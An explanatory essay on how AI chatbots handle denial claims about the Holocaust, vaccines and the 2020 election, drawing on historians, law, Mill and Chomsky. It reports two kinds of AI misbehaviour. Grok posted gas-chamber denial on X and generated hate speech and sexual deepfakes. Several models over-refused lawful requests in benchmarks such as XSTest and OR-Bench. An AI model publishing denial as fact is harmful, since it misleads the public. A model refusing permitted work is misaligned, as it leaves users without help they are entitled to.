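# Answering sincere questions about denial claims versus writing denialist content on request

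## Denial, doubt and requests for persuasive text

Some people ask AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok whether a claim that denies a well-known fact is true, while others ask for text that will make other people believe it. For example, one user has seen a video claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were only for disinfection, and asks why that is wrong. Another asks for a one-page leaflet, ready to print, arguing that it is right. Both requests mention the same camp and the same chemical, so a filter that looked only for those words would treat them alike. But the leaflet would be propaganda for readers who will never see the explanation the first user gets.

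One view is that a model should refuse to discuss the denial claim and state the facts instead. Another is that it should discuss the claim freely and also write the leaflet, since adults can judge arguments for themselves. A third is that it should answer the question but decline to write the leaflet.

In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted in French the denialist claim that the gas chambers were designed for disinfection against typhus rather than for mass executions. According to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, the post had a million views and was still online two days later, when Paris prosecutors said they had added it to an investigation of X. A chatbot's reply on a public network is itself a publication, so a wrong answer there can spread denial as a leaflet would.

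### What denialism is

Denialism means rejecting a well-established fact by methods that imitate inquiry. A single factual assertion that supports it, like the one about disinfection, is a denial claim. This use of "denialism" goes back to the Hoofnagle brothers, who in 2007 described the use of "rhetorical arguments to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none". They listed five tactics, which *Manifestation of Health Denialism in Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccination* summarises: alleging conspiracies, citing sources selectively, relying on fake experts, setting impossible expectations and committing general logical fallacies. Diethelm and McKee, two public health researchers, took up the idea in *Denialism*, published in the *European Journal of Public Health* in 2009.

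The tactics support one another. When nearly all specialists agree, a denialist can call their agreement evidence of a conspiracy, selectively cite the one paper that disagrees, and have a fake expert vouch for it. Tobacco companies went about this methodically. Diethelm and McKee recount that in the 1980s a senior executive at Philip Morris developed a plan to recruit scientists, known internally as "Whitecoats", to counter the growing evidence on second-hand smoke. Front organisations directed by law firms did most of the work and hid their links to the industry. Impossible expectations, which are demands for a kind of proof that no study could supply, are harder to spot because asking for more proof is normally a good habit.

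Loaded questions matter more for chatbots than they did for pamphlets. A loaded question contains a claim as an assumption. Someone who asks why doctors hid the link between vaccines and autism has already asserted that the link exists and that doctors hid it. The asker may have no use for an answer, since the question itself influences whoever reads it, and may respond to each reply with a new question. A sincere question, by contrast, comes from someone who wants to know the answer and could be persuaded by it. Convinced deniers can ask sincere questions, and so can people whose phrasing is hostile or clumsy.

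The wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is sincere. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations between people and Grok on X, reproduces an exchange in which a user asks about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based vaccine preservative. The user then asks whether humans have methylmercury in their bodies, and whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, is a reliable source. Either a worried parent or someone collecting replies to post could ask those questions in that order.

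Scholars of denialism also have difficulty judging people's intentions. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes a later definition of denialism as a "motivated, systematic use of rhetorical tactics", which rules out honest error. The article says that intentions are hard to establish, though not impossible with a detailed enough description of the case. Selective use of evidence is weak proof of bad faith on its own. McKee and Diethelm (2010), in *How the growth of denialism undermines public health*, connect it with confirmation bias, the general human tendency to seek out information that fits existing beliefs. Doubt can also be appropriate, and *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* distinguishes science denial from the healthy scepticism that new and questionable findings deserve. It therefore seems safer to call a text or a method denialist than to apply the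 word to the person typing.

### How settled the three subjects are

The Holocaust is beyond serious dispute. Nazi Germany murdered six million European Jews, and more than one million people, most of them Jews, died at Auschwitz-Birkenau. The evidence includes the perpetrators' own documents and confessions, survivors' testimony, population records and the remains of the camps. Historians still disagree about particulars, such as when the Nazi leadership decided on extermination and how many people died at individual sites, and deniers often present those disagreements as doubt about whether the Holocaust happened. Similarly, they use the fact that the SS fumigated clothing with Zyklon B to claim that the gas chambers, where the SS killed people with the same poison, were for disinfection.

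When discussing vaccines, a model has to separate refuted claims from reasonable questions. The claim that vaccines cause autism comes mostly from a 1998 study of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal that published the study withdrew it because it contained falsified data. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reports that later research contradicted the claim and that the World Health Organization restated in December 2025 that there is no link. One of the largest studies followed more than 650,000 children in Denmark from the age of one, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) reports that the risk of autism did not differ significantly between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not, and that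 this also held for children with autistic siblings.

Vaccines do have side effects. The manufacturer of the first rotavirus vaccine on the US market withdrew it in 1999 after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can, rarely, cause inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. These risks are real, and a model that treats a parent's question about them as anti-vaccine talk gives worse information than a package leaflet, which lists known side effects.

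A single bad inference often turns side-effect data into a denial claim. In November 2026 Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once chaired, posted that the measles vaccine is more likely to kill than measles. X users attached a note to the post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *RFK Jr's Former Group Falsely Claims Measles Jab Is Deadlier* (2026), pointing out that the claim misuses a federal database of unverified reports. Anyone can find deaths in the database that followed a vaccination, but most are coincidental, while measles kills one to three people in every thousand cases.

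Many people could sincerely ask whether childhood vaccines cause autism. WPXI's *CDC director draws doubts from employees and ire from legislators* cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which about one in six Americans believed that they do, and roughly another one in five did not know.

Donald Trump and his allies claimed that he lost the 2020 US presidential election because of fraud. They brought more than sixty lawsuits over the election and lost nearly all of them, some for lack of evidence and some on procedural grounds. Georgia recounted its paper ballots by hand and confirmed Joe Biden's win there. In Maricopa County, Arizona, Republican state senators hired a firm whose chief executive had promoted fraud claims, and its review found a slightly larger margin for Biden.

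Those results apply only to claims about 2020. Officials do make mistakes, a few people do vote illegally, and a close count can change on review. An accusation about last week's vote, even if it is baseless, is not yet denial in the strict sense, because nobody has had time to establish the fact it would deny. A model whose training ended before the vote has even less information. Unlike with Auschwitz, where the facts are settled, the accurate reply about a recent vote is sometimes that the matter is still open, along with who will decide it and when.

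### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

A developer who has a model follow official sources still has to judge evidence, because those sources can change their claims, as the CDC did in 2025. Until November of that year, its website accurately stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The CDC replaced that text on 19 November, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility for infant vaccines. A spokesman for Kennedy's department told CBS News that this was a "common-sense update" in the interest of transparency.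 The Autism Science Foundation said it was "appalled".

The page's argument is a fairly pure example of impossible expectations. Studies can repeatedly fail to find an effect, but they cannot exclude every effect that somebody might imagine. Some of the supporting detail is accurate. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence on diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccines was inadequate to accept or reject a link, and a model should be able to acknowledge that. The page also acknowledges that federal reviews found no association for MMR with a high strength of evidence, but it discounts the finding because the studies were observational. It omits the Danish study of more than 650,000 children, yet includes a study that reported a threefold risk after hepatitis B vaccination of newborns, which a federal review had judged insufficient. Truthout's *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax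 Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* reports the retraction of a 2010 paper that appears to be this study.

The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but marked it with an asterisk. In April 2026, the footnote said the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. In July, while Cassidy's support for the nominee to lead the CDC was uncertain, the health department replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this "a sign of good faith", according to *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website on vaccines* (Owermohle, 2026). *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) noted the next day that the disputed claim itself remained, and it was still the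 first of the page's key points in early September. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported in August that Kennedy had produced no evidence for a link between vaccines and autism after more than a year of looking.

A model that answers from older training text may repeat the CDC's former position, while the same model with web search may retrieve the new one. America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026, shows what happens when a chatbot relies only on official sources. A reporter asked it 37 questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. On vaccines and autism, it replied that CDC pages disagree, quoted both versions and said it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine. This reply described the government's website correctly but was a poor answer for a parent.

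The chatbot did worse on the hepatitis B shot for newborns, answering all three versions of the question incorrectly. It said its rule was to prefer the agency that runs the program and then the most recent official page. The most recent page no longer recommended the shot for every newborn, but a federal judge had put that change on hold in March.

A model that draws on more kinds of institution is less affected by a change at any one of them. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) put 100 consumer health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and coded the 615 sources it cited. Over 75% came from established institutions, including the Mayo Clinic, Britain's National Health Service and Wikipedia. This count doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Still, a model with that range of sources can report the CDC's wording as the CDC's position and explain why large studies and the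 World Health Organization support the opposite conclusion. It could also tell the user who asked Grok about the agency's reliability that it now varies by page, which would be more useful than a general verdict.

### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A language model first learns to predict text by training on data that includes both denial literature and rebuttals of it. At that stage it will continue a denialist leaflet about as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Developers then train it on sample requests with replies they consider good, and on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies. Several companies also write down the conduct they want, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and use these rules to produce or grade training examples.

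Training produces a tendency, which can generalise badly. If most training examples that mention Holocaust denial end in a refusal, the model may refuse a history student as well as a propagandist. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Training that rewards agreeable replies may instead make the model more likely to accept whatever a confident user asserts.

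The system prompt contains standing instructions from the operator, the business or developer that deploys the model, and the model receives it before the user's first message. A Holocaust museum might instruct its chatbot to examine denial claims in detail, while a homework app for young children might have its chatbot refer questions about them to a teacher. A few lines can greatly change a model's answers. After Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that had told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

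Many services add filters, separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers or the draft before the user sees it. A filter can block a denialist leaflet that the model would otherwise produce, but it can also block an accurate rebuttal that quotes a denier. Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and the same model may behave differently in its developer's own app than in another company's product.

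### A scale of requests

Several other requests lie between the question about the disinfection claim and the order for a leaflet. In rough order:

1. The user asks for the evidence: how do historians know that the SS used the chambers to kill?
2. The user puts the claim forward as something they believe or half believe, and asks for a response.
3. The user asks what deniers argue, where the arguments came from and why some people find them convincing.
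4. The user wants the denier's case for a further purpose, such as a character's lines in a play or a classroom exercise in rebuttal.
5. The user asks for persuasive denialist text, meaning text that argues for the claim as true and that someone could publish or send as it stands. The leaflet belongs here.
6. The user asks for such text in bulk, say a hundred posts in different voices for different audiences.

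The information changes less along this scale than one might expect, since a thorough answer at step 3 contains most of what a leaflet writer would need. The steps differ more in whether a rebuttal accompanies the claim and whether the text would persuade a reader who never saw the conversation. Bulk production matters to the extent that the labour of writing was holding propagandists back. A request's place on the scale does not reveal its motive. A researcher building a detector for denialist posts may need samples from step 5, and a denier may go to step 3 for material. Hardly anyone objects to step 1. Disagreement starts at step 2, because some people think that arguing with a denial claim already concedes too much.

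## The case for refusing denial and rebutting it

### Discussing deniers without debating them

The French historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet thought that arguing with Holocaust deniers concedes too much, yet he wrote some of the most detailed rebuttals of their work. He specialized in ancient Greece, and both his parents had died at Auschwitz. He took up the subject of denial because *Le Monde* printed an article on 29 December 1978 by Robert Faurisson, a lecturer in literature, who claimed that the gas chambers had never existed. Voelke (2020), in *«Un Eichmann de papier»*, recounts that Faurisson had written to the paper for years, and that the editors made sure to print a reply on the next page by Georges Wellers, a historian who had survived Auschwitz and Buchenwald. Less than three weeks later, Faurisson used the French right-of-reply law to get a second long letter printed. In Vidal-Naquet's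 view, denial stopped being marginal the day Faurisson appeared in *Le Monde*, even with an immediate refutation.

Vidal-Naquet's rule was that one can and should discuss deniers, but not hold discussions with them. The philosophy teacher Flore d'Ambrosio-Boudet reproduces it in *Peut-on tout dire ?* for use in French schools. Discussing deniers means analysing their texts as one would dissect a lie, and asking where they came from and why. Vidal-Naquet refused to hold discussions with them because he thought a dialogue, even between enemies, needs some common ground, in this case a shared respect for the truth, which deniers lack. He compared the denier to a sophist, who resembles someone telling the truth. The way to answer such a man is to take his arguments apart piece by piece, for the benefit of everyone else.

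One example is the rebuttal of the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection. The SS deloused clothing in separate rooms, and deniers point out that the walls of those rooms contain more residue of cyanide, the poison that Zyklon B gives off, than the ruins of the gas chambers. But lice survive far higher concentrations of the gas than people do, so delousing took more gas than killing people did, and many hours rather than minutes. A January 1943 letter from the camp's SS construction office also refers to a cellar in one of the crematoria as a "gassing cellar", and prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria described the killings there. This evidence explains why the claim is false without treating Faurisson as a colleague with a rival theory.

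Deborah Lipstadt, an American historian of the Holocaust, took a similar position. Times Higher Education's *A second world war of words* quotes her book on denial: "The deniers want to be thought of as 'the other side'." She argued that sharing a stage with them gives them that status, however badly they do in the debate. She compared arguing over whether the Holocaust happened to arguing over whether the Roman Empire existed. Critics called her position inconsistent with the free pursuit of ideas. She replied that they had failed to see how ludicrous denial is, and attributed this to the notion that everyone's view has equal stature.

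The British writer David Irving sued Lipstadt in 1996 for calling him a Holocaust denier, and lost. Her defense used a method close to Vidal-Naquet's. Historians traced Irving's claims to his sources and showed where he had altered or misread them, while Lipstadt herself did not testify.

Five years after the judgment, the US television network C-SPAN wanted to broadcast a talk by Lipstadt and, for balance, a speech by Irving. According to HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, a C-SPAN producer explained the policy to a *Washington Post* columnist by saying, "We ask ourselves, 'Is there an opposing view of this?'" In a letter to the *New York Times*, Lipstadt (2005) said she would gladly appear on C-SPAN, but not in "a debate that is no debate", and asked how one can debate a person who deliberately falsifies history.

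*C-Span's Mistake*, her account for History News Network, describes how she learned that C-SPAN would show Irving whether she appeared or not. Her refusal meant he might get an hour on television unchallenged, but appearing would have given him the debate that deniers had long wanted. She stayed away, and C-SPAN kept to its plan for Irving until it faced a wave of public criticism. Declining to debate worked in this case partly because other people with access to newspapers objected publicly.

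### From the television studio to the chatbot

Developers train AI models to be even-handed, which gives the models something like C-SPAN's habit. When a user asks for the arguments for and against a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, two balanced lists are usually a good answer. But if the user asks for the arguments for and against the existence of gas chambers at Auschwitz, two lists of five points each would repeat *Le Monde*'s layout, with Faurisson on one page and Wellers on the next. A hurried reader would conclude from the layout alone that the matter is open.

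In one respect the model would be doing something worse than C-SPAN. The network had Irving's speech on tape, but the model would have to write the denier's side itself, and might write it more fluently than he could. The user could then copy that list without the other and have most of a leaflet. The historians' argument is strongest here. A model can decline to write the two lists, say that one side has no serious case, and explain what deniers claim and why each claim fails.

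The comparison is weaker in other respects. Lipstadt's point about the stage assumes an audience and a scholar with a reputation to lend. A private conversation with a chatbot has neither, though a user can give it an audience by posting a screenshot. Vidal-Naquet also worried about publicity. In *Some Thoughts on Pierre Vidal-Naquet's Assassin's of Memory*, the American law professor Tuerkheimer describes how someone denies the Holocaust, someone else objects, and the quarrel attracts coverage that spreads the denial further than silence would have. But a user who pastes a denial claim into a chat has already seen it, so silence would not shield them from it. The worry makes more sense on X, where strangers can read what Grok writes.

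The biggest difference is who is asking. Both historians were talking about people like Faurisson and Irving, who had published falsehoods for years and knew the evidence. A model usually has only a few lines of text about its user. Lipstadt's objection to debating someone who deliberately lies doesn't apply to a sixteen-year-old who saw a video.

The historians' approach also transfers unevenly to other subjects. It is reasonable to ask whether there is an opposing view about the risks of a particular vaccine or a vote that officials are still counting, but not about Auschwitz. A model that follows this approach therefore has to identify which questions have only one defensible answer. This was easier for Lipstadt and Vidal-Naquet because they worked on one of the clearest cases.

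### What French and German law forbid

France and Germany have turned part of this view into criminal law. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 made it an offence to publicly contest the crimes against humanity defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. As d'Ambrosio-Boudet recounts, parliament widened the offence in 2017 to cover denying or grossly playing down other genocides for which a French or international court has punished someone, including the genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda. The Constitutional Council removed provisions that would have covered the Armenian genocide.

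Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, allows up to five years in prison for anyone who publicly or at a meeting approves of, denies or plays down the genocide committed under Nazi rule, in a way liable to disturb the public peace. It also covers producing such material to distribute it, so someone who has a denialist leaflet written for distribution in Germany could be committing an offence before handing out a copy.

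Teachers and researchers keep a good deal of freedom under both laws. The German code exempts material that serves civic education, art, research, teaching or reporting on current or historical events. The French article has no such list, but it punishes contesting the crimes, and a historian who quotes Faurisson to refute him isn't contesting them. The Constitutional Council upheld the article in 2016 and found that it does not prohibit historical debate.

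A model that refused to discuss the disinfection claim would therefore be stricter than German criminal law. Both laws depend on what a speaker does with a denial claim, and neither bans the subject itself. Both also deal mainly with public speech, so a chatbot's denial in a social network reply is much closer to what they target than the same denial in a private chat. Elsewhere, denial may be legal. Tuerkheimer notes that the United States cannot ban an idea for being wrong or even obscene, and most large developers are American.

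People can refuse to debate deniers without wanting to prosecute them, as Vidal-Naquet and Lipstadt did. In 2005 Vidal-Naquet signed an appeal by French historians for the repeal of the Gayssot Act and other laws about the past. The Forward's *Deborah Lipstadt Explains Why Holocaust Denial Shouldn't Be a Crime* quotes Lipstadt's objections: "Who would define Holocaust denial? Who would write the legislation?" She also doubted that a judge or jury with no knowledge of history could rule on it. Developers also have to define denial when they write down what their models should decline, though their mistakes don't carry the risk of sending someone to prison.

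### Grok and the Paris inquiry

The French law was tested in an unusual way in November 2025, when Grok posted the disinfection claim in a comment under a convicted Holocaust denier's post. Grok cited the gas chambers' ventilation as support. The comment also called the mass murder a "narrative", according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*. It stayed up for about three days. In other posts, Grok listed Jewish public figures.

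The Auschwitz Memorial drew attention to the exchange and objected that it distorted history and broke X's rules. Three French ministers, who are legally required to report possible crimes, reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor. The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* adds that the government called the content "manifestly illicit" and alerted the digital regulator and a police platform for illegal content. The rights groups Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint.

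In later posts, Grok said that its reply had been wrong and was no longer online, and cited the historical evidence for the gassings (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). Those posts were accurate, but a correction on a social network may not reach the people who saw the original.

In November 2025, the prosecutors added the denial to an inquiry they had opened on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about bias in X's algorithms, one of them from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) reports that they also added suspected complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children that November. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes, after Grok had generated large numbers of them. They also allege that Grok let users generate hate speech, and experts they consulted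 believed that safeguards could have prevented this.

On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Berry (2026) reports in *France* that X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "law enforcement theater". The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. In *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, Turki (2026) quotes Musk calling the inquiry a "politically motivated criminal investigation".

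In May the case passed to investigating judges, who in France take over serious or complex inquiries from the prosecutor. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. The judges could summon them for this or, if they did not appear, issue a warrant with the same effect. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* shows that denial of crimes against humanity was still among the suspected offences. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). A formal investigation is not a conviction, and French courts have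 yet to decide who, if anyone, is criminally responsible when a chatbot posts denial.

The Grok case supports the demand for rebuttal more than the demand for refusal. Grok's denial was a comment in a thread, not an essay someone had requested, so a rule against writing denialist leaflets would not have prevented it. Grok needed to get the history right in an ordinary reply. Someone who thinks models should write anything adults ask for can object to the comment as strongly as someone who favours refusal, because Grok presented a falsehood as fact. People who favour refusal can still fairly cite the comment's million views as evidence of how far a model's denial can spread.

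### The user who doubts and asks

Neither Vidal-Naquet's rule nor Lipstadt's gives much guidance on a user who half believes the disinfection claim and wants to know what is wrong with it. Refusing to debate such a person treats them like a committed denier such as Faurisson, and they may conclude that there is no answer to the claim.

Vidal-Naquet saw a version of this happen. In February 1979, after Faurisson's articles, 34 historians signed a declaration in *Le Monde* that Vidal-Naquet had drafted with the historian Léon Poliakov. They addressed it to the generation that had not felt the shock of 1945 and was asking questions, and most of it set out facts. But near the end they told readers not to ask how such a mass murder had been technically possible, since it was possible because it had happened. Serge Thion, a researcher whom Vidal-Naquet had known in an anti-apartheid committee and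 thought balanced, publicly supported Faurisson the next year. In his book he cited that sentence as the point where the historians had stopped persuading him. Thion's explanation may be self-serving, but the sentence gave him an easy justification, and Voelke notes that Vidal-Naquet later admitted the wording was a mistake, while standing by the substance.

A model's refusal can easily sound like that sentence. A doubter who asks about ventilation and gets the reply "I can't discuss Holocaust denial" learns that the subject is closed but not why.

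People who hold this view reply that a model that refuses should always explain what it won't do and then give the facts. Tuerkheimer, who lost relatives in the Holocaust, argues that someone has to answer denial claims because many listeners will take silence as further proof of them. He says that answering takes detailed knowledge, not just an unshakable belief that six million Jews died, and he thinks a weak rebuttal could do more harm than good. The AI Index of the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, scores models both on whether they recognise antisemitic content and on how well they counter it.

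In an early example of this kind of reply, a reader complained that a history website only criticised deniers, and asked it to publish their essays as the deniers would want them presented, so that people could judge for themselves. Gordon McFee, one of the volunteers who answered readers' questions, declined and explained that the site existed to present the truth about the Holocaust, which included rebutting deniers, and not to debate them.

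This addition makes the view much more workable, but also less of a refusal. A model that tells the doubter about lice, cyanide and the letter of January 1943 has answered the question, even if it begins by declining to treat the matter as a debate. For some users, that opening may be what does the damage, because it suggests they asked in bad faith. How much this matters depends on whether evidence from a chatbot can change a believer's mind, which researchers have tested in experiments.

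McFee's reader wanted the site to include the deniers' essays without rebuttals, and said that leaving the essays out made the site less credible to people like him. A model that follows McFee will summarise the essays' arguments and explain where they go wrong, but will not write a new essay. Some readers will take such a refusal as proof that the site or the model is hiding something.

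## The case for open discussion and writing on request

Some people would give McFee's reader what he wanted and have a model write the Auschwitz leaflet too. They can hold this view without thinking that denial is respectable or that a model may present falsehoods as facts. On a careful version of the view, a model should tell a user who asks about the disinfection claim that it is false. It should also write a text arguing for the claim on request, because the text belongs to the user, who decides how to use it and is responsible for the result, including in court.

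### Mill on beliefs that nobody contests

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for hearing false opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that silencing an opinion harms even the people who reject it, because they lose the chance to correct themselves if it is true and to understand the truth more clearly by seeing it challenged if it is false. A true belief that nobody contests becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth", which people repeat without knowing the grounds for it and eventually without knowing what it means. Mill warned that such beliefs tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". A student who has learned that six million Jews died, but not how historians know it, is vulnerable in this way to a denialist video about cyanide residues.

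Mill also considered the approach McFee took, in which teachers describe the opposing case and refute it. He thought this was not enough, and that people should hear the arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them". Where no such opponents exist, he wanted someone to invent them and supply the best case that a skilful devil's advocate could think of. A chatbot seems well suited to making that case.

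In 2006, after an Austrian court imprisoned David Irving for denying the Holocaust, the philosopher Peter Singer used Mill's phrase about dead dogma to argue for Irving's release. Three of Singer's grandparents died after the Nazis deported them. He thought imprisoning Irving would lead people who doubted the Holocaust to suspect that evidence alone could not refute him.

*Holocaust Denial* (2006), an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, questioned whether Mill's argument covers historical falsehoods, since his examples concern religious and metaphysical opinion. This seems too quick, because Mill also mentions the theory that the sun goes round the earth, which is an error of fact. He says that people don't understand the true theory until they know why the other one fails. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. The evidence for the Holocaust is about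 as one-sided as historical evidence gets, but deniers do raise objections, so some people need to learn how to answer them.

Mill's own account of who benefits from debate is a bigger difficulty. He expected it to help calmer bystanders who heard both sides, not to convert committed partisans, and he wrote that errors harden into prejudices when people attend to only one side. A denier's case written for a student who is about to study the rebuttal fits this account well, but a leaflet for strangers' letterboxes doesn't, because most of its readers will hear only the leaflet's side. Mill would still have opposed banning the leaflet, but he was objecting to coercion by governments or public opinion, and a company that declines to write a leaflet doesn't stop the user from writing one.

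### Chomsky's defence of Faurisson

The American linguist Noam Chomsky defended Robert Faurisson's right to publish without accepting his conclusions. Chomsky (1981), in *His Right to Say It*, recounts that Serge Thion asked him in the autumn of 1979 to sign a petition asking the authorities to protect Faurisson's safety and legal rights. Faurisson's university had suspended him from teaching after threats of violence, and he faced a trial for falsifying history. Chomsky was one of the petition's 500 foreign signers. Pierre Vidal-Naquet called the petition scandalous because he thought it treated Faurisson's conclusions as real discoveries. Chomsky replied that the word "findings" in the petition was neutral, since one can say that a man's published findings were worthless.

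Thion then asked for a short statement on the civil liberties involved, and Chomsky wrote one and told him to use it as he wished. It became the preface to Faurisson's book. Chomsky tried to withdraw it when a French writer warned him that readers would take it as support, but it was too late to stop publication.

The preface, *Some Elementary Comments on The Rights of Freedom of Expression* (Chomsky, 1980), argued that free expression needs defending above all for ideas that most people find horrendous, because popular ideas need no defence, and that this holds whether or not Faurisson was right. Elsewhere Chomsky had called the Holocaust "the most fantastic outburst of collective insanity in human history".

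He did not entirely separate the two matters. In his text printed in Faurisson's own book, he said that he knew little of Faurisson's work but still passed judgement on the man, writing that he had found no credible evidence of antisemitism and that Faurisson seemed to be "a relatively apolitical liberal of some sort". Apfelbaum (1982) objected more generally that treating the affair only as a question of free speech obscures the other moral and political questions, including what the deniers were writing.

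Even if Chomsky was right about the principle, it doesn't entitle Faurisson to anyone's help. Chomsky himself had said that people degrade themselves by debating certain issues, and gave the Holocaust as an example. When the American editor Martin Peretz accused him of denying his opponents free expression, Chomsky mocked the idea that refusing to debate someone limits their freedom. Deborah Lipstadt also refused to debate deniers, but in Times Higher Education's *Attack the lies, but let the liar speak*, she supported Irving's release from prison.

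A defender of writing on request could argue that a model is more like a word processor than a debating partner, and that a word processor that blocked certain opinions would be intolerable. The comparison is fair when the user has written a leaflet and wants the punctuation checked. But the right to publish has never included a right to a ghostwriter, which is the model's role when the user types one line and the model supplies the arguments, structure and wording.

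### People who need the argument stated well

Plenty of people who reject denial need a convincing version of it. If a history teacher gives a class a feeble version of the disinfection claim, the students may be unprepared for a better one online. Debaters have to argue whichever side they are assigned. A novelist whose book has a charming uncle with a theory about the 2020 election needs to make him convincing, or readers won't understand why his family listens. Content moderators have to recognise denial that avoids the usual words. Someone whose father blames vaccines for a grandchild's autism may want to rehearse the conversation before visiting him.

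These people need different things, though. The daughter needs to know what her father is likely to say and how to answer, so an account with replies would help her more than a one-sided text. The teacher may want students to read the claim before the rebuttal, but can hand out both in the same lesson. The uncle can make his case in a scene where other characters interrupt him. Moderators who train automatic filters have the best reason to want freestanding denialist posts, probably in large numbers, but there are few enough of these moderators that a company could give them separate access.

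Supporters of a permissive approach reply that a model often can't tell which of these people it is talking to. Any rule strict enough to stop a propagandist will also stop some of them, and many will resent having to explain themselves to a machine.

### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) is an early test of over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Some of the harmless prompts ask about violent events in history. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless set. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) has 80,000 harmless prompts generated by language models. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that developers often had to choose between answering more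 harmful prompts and refusing more harmless ones.

Both tests mainly detect models that react to alarming words. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested subjects closer to denial. In 2024 it gave six chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, including the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. According to a finding quoted in Reason magazine, they would generally argue one side of a question but not the other.

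The think tank repeated the exercise in 2025. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on themes including misinformation and elections. Refusals had fallen since 2024, and Alibaba's model was the most restrictive on sensitive issues. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write abstract arguments about a topic than social media posts.

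People disagree about whether refusing such a post is a mistake. In a test built on lawful prompts, each refusal counts as a restriction on speech, but someone who wants models to decline propaganda might consider some of those refusals correct. Openness also differs from accuracy. In October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked Grok 4 first for its overall "free-speech culture", a score that covered company policies and transparency as well as answers. The next month, Grok posted the disinfection claim on X.

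### Who decides what people may argue

FIRE's larger worry is that blocking speech before anyone has created it could turn AI into a tool of censorship for powerful companies and politicians. One model may also underlie hundreds of other firms' products, so its refusals can reach people who have never heard of its developer.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for this kind of influence by asking ten models from six companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow political criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it, although the researchers connected from Australia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law on insulting the monarchy. Some models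 refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, claiming a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote one criticising Donald Trump.

The Board could not determine the cause, which might be deliberate or an accident of the training data, and it did not test denial claims. The results still give a reason to distrust any rule about which leaflets a model may write. Someone has to decide what counts as denial, and governments take positions on that question. A company that followed the CDC's current page might have its model decline to write a leaflet saying that vaccines do not cause autism.

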